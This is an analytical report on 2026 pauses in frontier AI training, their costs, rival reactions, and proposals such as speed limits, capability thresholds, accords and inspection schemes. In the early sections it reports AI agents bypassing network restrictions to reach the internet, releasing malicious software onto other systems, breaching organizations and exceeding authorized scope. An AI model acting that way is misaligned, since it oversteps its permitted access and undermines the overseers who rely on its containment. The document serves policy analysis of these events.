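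OpenAI gave its own account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then resumed this work in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also cautious because early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed this and announced that it had restarted its large training run on 28 August under stricter security rules.

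Anthropic had its own incidents, including one in which its model Mythos 5 released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic then paused some training of unreleased models, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

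On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. In its incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, OpenAI admits that it had based its safety case on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, even though the reward system had correctly penalized the agent's behavior.

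The table lists the main pauses and delays. The entry on GPT-6.1 Astra is based on a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The other entries are based on the companies' own statements.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
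| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same, plus a need for more evidence of good behaviour |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorized actions by its models in tests |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | From September, until it had fixed the gap and tested the fix | An agent's access to the live internet |
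| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date reported | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, planned for November | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it |

### How much the slowdowns cost

OpenAI wrote in November that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. In August, it had estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it checked. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay to research probably cost it more, though smaller training runs and work on products continued.

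Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model by six weeks over safety concerns. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay is close to the median time that leading models have recently held first place, which is seven weeks. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and stopped the general release of new ones, as Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports. It promised to wait past January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

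Even so, the delay may not make Anthropic slower than it was in 2025. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic lost six full weeks of every year at that pace, it would still make

2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8

times as much progress as before. It is also not losing six full weeks, because smaller experiments have continued, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes.

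A delay in training is stronger evidence of restraint than a delay in release, because a developer that keeps a finished model off the market can still use it to build the next one. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release what they developed. Anthropic's new rule directly addresses the use of unreleased models to build new ones by requiring it to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, although the wait is short.

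### What rivals did during each pause

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by waiting. On his account, rivals used the time to catch up, as the race models would predict.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses probably overlapped, since both began after incidents in July. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, while its largest run was still on hold, so Anthropic could know from then on that its rival had slowed down. Anthropic disclosed its pause only at the end of August, after OpenAI had restarted that run. OpenAI may therefore have held back while believing that Anthropic was still training at full speed, which would count against the idea that developers slow down only if they know their rivals are doing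 the same.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent reached the internet. The wider pause was not yet public, so Anthropic can't have been taking advantage of it. On 9 November, though, it released two more models while OpenAI was reportedly holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic was also preparing its own slowdown, having disclosed in an investor filing on 26 October that it would delay pretraining a new model by more than a month.

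This order of events fits one company following its rival's restraint, as participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to do, but it fits equally well with both companies reacting separately to more dangerous models. OpenAI's statement of 30 November favours the second explanation, since the company complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It asked for shared standards but did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's.

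Support for slowing down was broader in words than in action. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, contrasts their support with the response of governments. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

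### Incidents, law and reputation

OpenAI cited specific incidents as reasons for its pauses in August and September, and the timing supports that explanation. The link to incidents is weaker for Anthropic's delay in November, which Amodei said no incident had prompted. But he had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

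He also argued that a slowdown made more sense in 2026 than in 2023, when campaigners called for one. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying those models for longer, but they have plenty to study in current models. This is close to Bostrom's argument for moving quickly to a capable system and pausing there.

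In June 2026, Anthropic shut down its latest models worldwide in response to national security orders from the Trump administration, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*. Because Anthropic was complying with orders, the shutdown doesn't show how much restraint a company would choose. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra in August, but the law may have influenced that decision too. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so OpenAI could have faced a penalty for ignoring its own threshold.

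The pressure from investors is harder to judge. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither company wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. He thought investors would push them to keep going, and AI stocks did fall after the calls for restraint in September. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. One day's price is weak evidence, especially since funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, but it suggests that a short delay need not frighten investors who already knew about it from the company's filing.

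### Sceptics

Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leading company can gain if everyone slows down, because its lead lasts longer. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suit it. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026).

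Self-interest of this kind explains a call for common rules better than it explains a pause by one company, because pausing alone gives up part of that company's lead. Tech Trenches therefore questions whether the pause was real. Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original schedule and won't see when training starts, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The products that bring in money arrived on time. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

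A pause made out of self-interest can reduce danger as much as one made on principle, but the motive helps predict how long the restraint will last. A company that slows down to protect its reputation or share price will probably speed up again when slowing down no longer helps. OpenAI's stated reasons for pausing are somewhat easier to believe than Anthropic's, because OpenAI had to admit embarrassing failures to explain its pauses.

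### Whether the pauses refute the models

Taken literally, Martin's prisoner's dilemma implies that neither company would slow down alone, but both did. Tan predicted that small disasters would not stop a race, but the Hugging Face attack, which did little economic damage, interrupted the training of some of the world's most capable models within weeks.

But Tan assumed that everyone suffers equally from a disaster, whereas much of the damage from an incident like this falls on the company responsible. A purely selfish developer can then have good reason to pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two weeks of training are worth $500 million to a company, and that another serious incident would cost it $4 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and government orders. If better security would cut the chance of an incident from 20% to 5%, a two-week pause to install it saves an expected

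0.15 × $4 billion = $600 million,

which is more than the pause costs. Before the first incident, the company might have put the chance at only 2%, and cutting that to 0.5% would have saved just $60 million. It would have kept training. Its values and its rivals are the same in both cases, and only its estimate of the danger has changed.

The same calculation shows when a company would not pause. Suppose the security work takes 12 weeks instead of two, so that the pause costs $3 billion, and an incident would also do $40 billion of damage to other people. The pause would save those people an expected $6 billion, but it would still save the company only $600 million, so the company has no selfish reason to wait. The actual pauses of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. They mostly lasted weeks, they followed dangers that the company could see, and they left products and smaller experiments largely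 unaffected. Anthropic's delay in November fits less well, because no incident forced it.

Models in which teams revise their estimates and choose repeatedly therefore match developers' behavior better than those in which a team picks one level of safety at the start. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can slow down when the hazard is high enough, but only if each can see what the other is doing. OpenAI's complaint shows that this condition does not yet hold.

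No company has yet faced the situation that most worried Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer believes that the decisive system is close and a rival is about to build it first. The nearest test may come in January 2027, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin pretraining. If Anthropic extended its delay after a competitor had released a clearly stronger AI system, that would be much better evidence against the race models than anything the companies did in 2026.

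## Proposals for changing the race

In 2026, companies slowed down when they judged that they themselves would gain more than they lost by it. Getting more restraint than that requires changing the conditions of the race. In models of the race, these are the size of the prize, the enmity between rivals, the number of teams, what the teams know, how much a team gives up for safety, and each team's freedom to choose its own speed. In 2001, Yudkowsky argued against using the law to change such conditions, and his reasons are a useful test of later proposals.

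### The case against regulation and relinquishment

Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be best able to make AI Friendly. He thought a review board would help only if some leading project understood the problem less well than the board did, and that the board would impose its ideas on the better projects too. He predicted that Congress would choose something like unbreakable commands built into every AI, because such rules sound safe and officials can enforce them.

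He also doubted that any law could require what makes an AI Friendly. If a law required programmers to write modular code (code in separate parts that fit together cleanly), someone who didn't understand the idea could still write code that looked modular to an inspector. Similarly, a court could confirm that an AI had certain features but not that those features made it Friendly.

Yudkowsky's objection to relinquishment depended on the technology. A ban on human cloning can work even if a few laboratories break it, because cloning has little effect on society while it stays rare and expensive. A ban on AI would have to stop everyone from ever building it. Otherwise a less careful state or faction would build it first, and he thought relinquishment made sense only if a few years' delay was worth that outcome.

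He preferred "selective support", in which people choose the technology they want developed first and support it. Each new supporter of a good project helps a little from the start, whereas a ban does nothing until its supporters have enough power to pass it. His institute therefore began its own Friendly AI project and tried to persuade other projects to take Friendliness seriously.

Several of his premises are weaker now. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, which come from very few suppliers and fill buildings that are hard to hide. A rule would therefore have to bind a few companies and governments instead of every programmer. The companies with some of the best researchers lost control of their own agents in 2026. A rule about speed also largely avoids the problem with modular code, since an inspector can check how long a company waited without knowing whether its AI is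 safe.

Better algorithms will eventually let people with far fewer chips match today's frontier abilities, and rules about safety itself still depend on tests that may not measure it. Selectively supporting careful projects also has a drawback, because each new project adds a team to the race, which usually makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 model.

### How many people have to cooperate

In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need. A unanimous strategy fails if a single group defects. A majoritarian one needs most voters, legislators or countries to cooperate, and a local one needs only a group with enough talent and money for a particular task. He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, but that majoritarian ones could sometimes work, given decades.

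A single team could build a Friendly AI, but this is a local strategy only if that first AI can protect people from unsafe ones built later. Otherwise the strategy also depends on every later developer being careful.

A pause by one company is a local strategy, and a federal law is a majoritarian one. Some unanimous strategies become closer to majoritarian because the chip supply is concentrated in a few countries. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could together deny most of the world the means to train a frontier model, at least for some years. A permanent worldwide ban would still need nearly everyone's cooperation, because the number of people able to break it would grow as the computing needed for a given level of AI fell.

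### The prize, enmity and the number of teams

A developer has less reason to hurry if it would gain less by winning or lose less by being beaten. A windfall clause would reduce what the winner keeps, and liability for harm would make winning recklessly less attractive. Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan for a federal law would keep existing liability in place even for companies that obeyed the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

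Enmity between competitors is harder to reduce by law. A company might care less about losing the race if it owned shares in its rivals, though competition authorities would have good reason to object. Between states, a first step might be to make it less likely that one mistakes another's accident for an attack. The White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

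Export controls are meant to keep some rivals out of the race. Amodei wants the United States to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to block Chinese companies from renting data centres remotely. He also wants stronger protection against theft and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he urged Congress to pass three bills on chips and equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

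He wants to lengthen the American lead so that American companies have time to be careful. This works in the 2013 model, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, controls could be worse than no controls if they left a very hostile rival only slightly behind.

### Two kinds of openness

Two of the race models differ on the effect of sharing information because their teams share different things. In the 2013 model, teams learn one another's capabilities but not their methods, and this often makes them more reckless. In Gan's model, full openness means that labs also share their methods, immediately and throughout the race, and this slows them as much as a common rule does.

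Sharing methods only once could increase the risk of disaster. In the 2013 model, if capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.6 points ahead, the risk is 40%. If the leader then publishes its methods and the gap shrinks to 0.3 points, the risk rises to 70%, because its rival no longer has to cut as many corners on safety to overtake it. Continuous sharing avoids this because nobody can get ahead by hurrying.

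Even if two companies shared all their methods, one could still get ahead by skipping six weeks of tests on its finished system and launching six weeks earlier. The companies would also need a rule about launches.

Companies can also reveal what they are doing, such as whether they have stopped a training run. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need this information. Independent evaluators inside a company could confirm a pause without publishing any methods. OpenAI has begun to publish a measure of its models' progress over time, which mainly shows rivals how advanced its models are. In the 2013 model, sharing that information could increase the danger unless the companies also agreed on limits.

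### Sharing the cost of safety

If every company has to pay for the same precautions, none of them loses ground by paying. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a step in this direction. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed it with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments:

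- to monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and ensure that they do not hack other systems
- to have an internal team check that these controls work
- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- to have an independent committee of the board oversee the results and see that problems are fixed

The signatories agreed to meet and develop common standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, the accord is not legally enforceable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

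The accord equalizes costs only if the companies do roughly the same work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so one company could commission a thorough audit and another a cheap one. The accord also doesn't limit how fast any company advances. Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

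### Limits on speed

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world does not yet have the technical and political means to slow down together. They did not propose a limit or say who would enforce one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps by making the possible need for coordination common knowledge, and that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

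Amodei had set out a plan for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. He had previously supported only laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures, because nobody knew exactly which risks would appear or how to test for them. Once the risks became clearer, he wanted the government to treat AI models somewhat like airliners. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a dangerous model's release.

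Amodei's November plan covers training and internal use as well as release, because an unreleased model can still speed up research. It has five parts: risk assessments, mandatory tests, evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a rule tying the pace of development to progress in safety. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests. Under the last part, the authorities could stop a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits before safeguards had caught up. Individual states could set stricter rules.

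Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes a proposed speed limit that would bar a company from using a frontier model with significantly higher capabilities to improve future frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this waiting period considerably. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety work, and Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

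In the earlier example, *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling of capability takes 30 days, so 20 doublings take 248 days. If each doubling comes from one new model and research stops during every wait, a 60-day wait after each of the first 19 models adds 1,140 days, for a total of 1,388, or almost four years. With a 14-day wait, the total is only 514 days. More importantly, the time between models can never be shorter than the wait, so progress could not keep accelerating unless each model was a bigger jump than the last.

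The real effect would be smaller, because older models would continue to do research during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Fourteen successive gains of 5% would almost double a model's capability, though none of them may count as "significantly higher". To prevent this, the agency would need to measure each model against the last one that had completed a wait.

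In November, OpenAI proposed limiting capability instead of time. Its proposal would set evolving limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should be monitorability, roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing. The proposal does not name anyone who would enforce the limits.

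OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Companies could compare results only if they used the same text and divided it up in the same way. A model could also get better at hacking through practice without getting better at predicting ordinary text, which is presumably one reason for the other tests.

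A threshold would let companies race at full speed until they reached it. While the leader stopped to prove that its safeguards were adequate, the others would catch up, and all of them might resume the race almost tied. In the 2013 model, a near tie is the most dangerous position when capabilities are public, so a threshold works best if the rule on safeguards stays strict after companies pass it.

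In Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposes limiting research through a second accord, in which companies would promise to use at least 75% of their computing power to serve users. He cites an estimate that they now use less than 40% for this. If the labs in Gan's model followed this rule and also kept 5% for safety, they could use at most 20% for capability research. The race would then last between 22 and 30 months instead of 18, with a 47% to 75% chance of catastrophe. This would be an improvement, but a much smaller one than the labs would get from a common rule that set the best speed.

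The table compares the 2026 proposals, including a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders.

| Proposal | Main change | Enforcer | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | New tools for coordination | None | None |
| White House accord | Shared safety controls | Company boards, with outside auditors | None |
| Amodei's June plan | Tests before release | Government | Only on releases |
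| Amodei's November plan | Tests, waits and blocks on training | Government, with licensed testers | 60 to 90 days or more before a new model helps to build others |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Safeguards required at each level | Not named | A stop at each threshold until safeguards are adequate |
| Thayer's second accord | Less computing for research | Evaluators inside companies, without legal force | Indirect |
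| Casar and Sanders' bill | Ban on superintelligence | Government | A permanent ceiling |

Neither Amodei's plan nor the ban is law. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress. Democrats, whose leaders have called for a bill, take control of both houses in January 2027 but may face resistance from the White House.

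### Regulatory capture, smaller companies and China

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and keep newcomers out. This is known as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it.

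Amodei's June plan would partly address this concern by limiting the government's power to the four named dangers, protecting against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and exempting companies below the compute threshold. But Anthropic also promised substantial money to support its legislative proposal, so critics have reason to ask whose interests the details would serve.

The waiting period is less suspect than the tests because it applies to whoever builds a significantly better model, which gives smaller companies time to catch up. Tests and evaluators put smaller companies at a disadvantage because they cost about the same for a company of any size. A bill of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of the budget of a company spending $50 billion, but 10% for one spending $500 million. A government could remove most of this disadvantage by paying for the tests itself.

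Competition with China is the harder objection to answer, and President Trump has used it to argue for lighter rules. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait delayed American companies by three full months with each generation of models, and Chinese companies did not slow down at all, the lead would disappear after two to four generations. That is the worst case, since some research would continue during the wait and Chinese companies would have less new American work to learn from. Export controls might preserve more of the lead, but they can't guarantee it. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed the employees' statement and commented that pacing "works only if it is done internationally".

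Thayer prefers the accord partly because he thinks agencies make rules too slowly for AI, and because it lets American companies keep pace with China. Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts expect it to leave the most dangerous advances untouched. Amodei rejects a pause or ban as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes safe AI is possible and very beneficial. The disagreement is mostly about whether safe AI is possible. If nobody can make superintelligence safe, a 90-day wait only delays the disaster, and a lead over China doesn't help.

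### Sabotage or agreement between states

No government can impose a waiting period on another, so a rule between states needs either a threat or a bargain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a threat. If one state came close to controlling superintelligence alone, its rivals would fear either domination or an AI that nobody could control. They would therefore sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bombing data centres. A state that expected this would have little to gain from seeking sole control. The paper calls this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

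Unlike a nuclear power, which can retaliate after an attack, a state that relies on sabotage for deterrence has to act before its rival succeeds, without knowing exactly when that will be. In the example with an *r* of 1.2, the second ten doublings of capability take 60 days. A government that waited for clear proof might act too late, but one that acted on early signs might start a war over an ordinary commercial project. Sabotage would also do little against a state that already had a copy of the model and enough hidden chips to run it.

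Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. States would race only if they thought superintelligence could give them decisive power over others, but that prospect would also give their rivals a strong reason to attack before it is built. A system able to overpower a foreign army might also escape its makers' control, or let a few people overpower their own country's courts and legislature.

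Katzke and Futerman therefore think states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Suppose that a state values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, racing together at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If *p* is the chance that its rival holds back, restraint is better when

3*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 50%. If racing alone were worth 4, as in a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that a victory in the race would be dangerous for the winner. A government confident that it could control superintelligence would put a higher value on racing alone and might not be persuaded.

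Both approaches assume that other states would react violently to a bid for domination. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on that reaction to deter everyone, while Katzke and Futerman treat it as a reason to agree on limits before anyone has to carry out a threat. An agreement seems safer, because a mistaken suspicion could lead to an inspection instead of an attack. Both approaches require each side to know what the other is doing.

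### What inspectors would have to detect

Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would first have to look for hidden data centres. They could follow chips from the factory and watch for unusual electricity use and cooling equipment. If a banned training run takes 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need about 2.9 million days to finish the run. A cluster of 29,000 chips could finish it in 100 days, while a secret cluster of 1,000 would need almost eight years.

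Better algorithms make it easier to hide training. If they become three times as efficient each year, after three years the same 1,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 107 days. An agreement that limited the number of operations used in training would therefore have to lower that limit regularly, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

Governments would also have to check what known data centres were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could then repeat short parts of the run to check whether the recorded training produced the snapshots. This would make it hard for a developer to pass off a large banned run as many small permitted ones. Governments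 would still have to trust the chips, and inspections could reveal the secrets that export controls are meant to protect.

Amodei's waiting period would be harder to verify than a limit on training, because a model that helps to design its successor mostly reads and writes text and code, as it does for any customer. Inspectors would need records of which model did which work, and would have to check that nobody had passed off a new model's ideas as a person's or an older model's. Exempting safety work would add another difficulty, since some safety research, like the training behind InstructGPT, also makes a model more useful.
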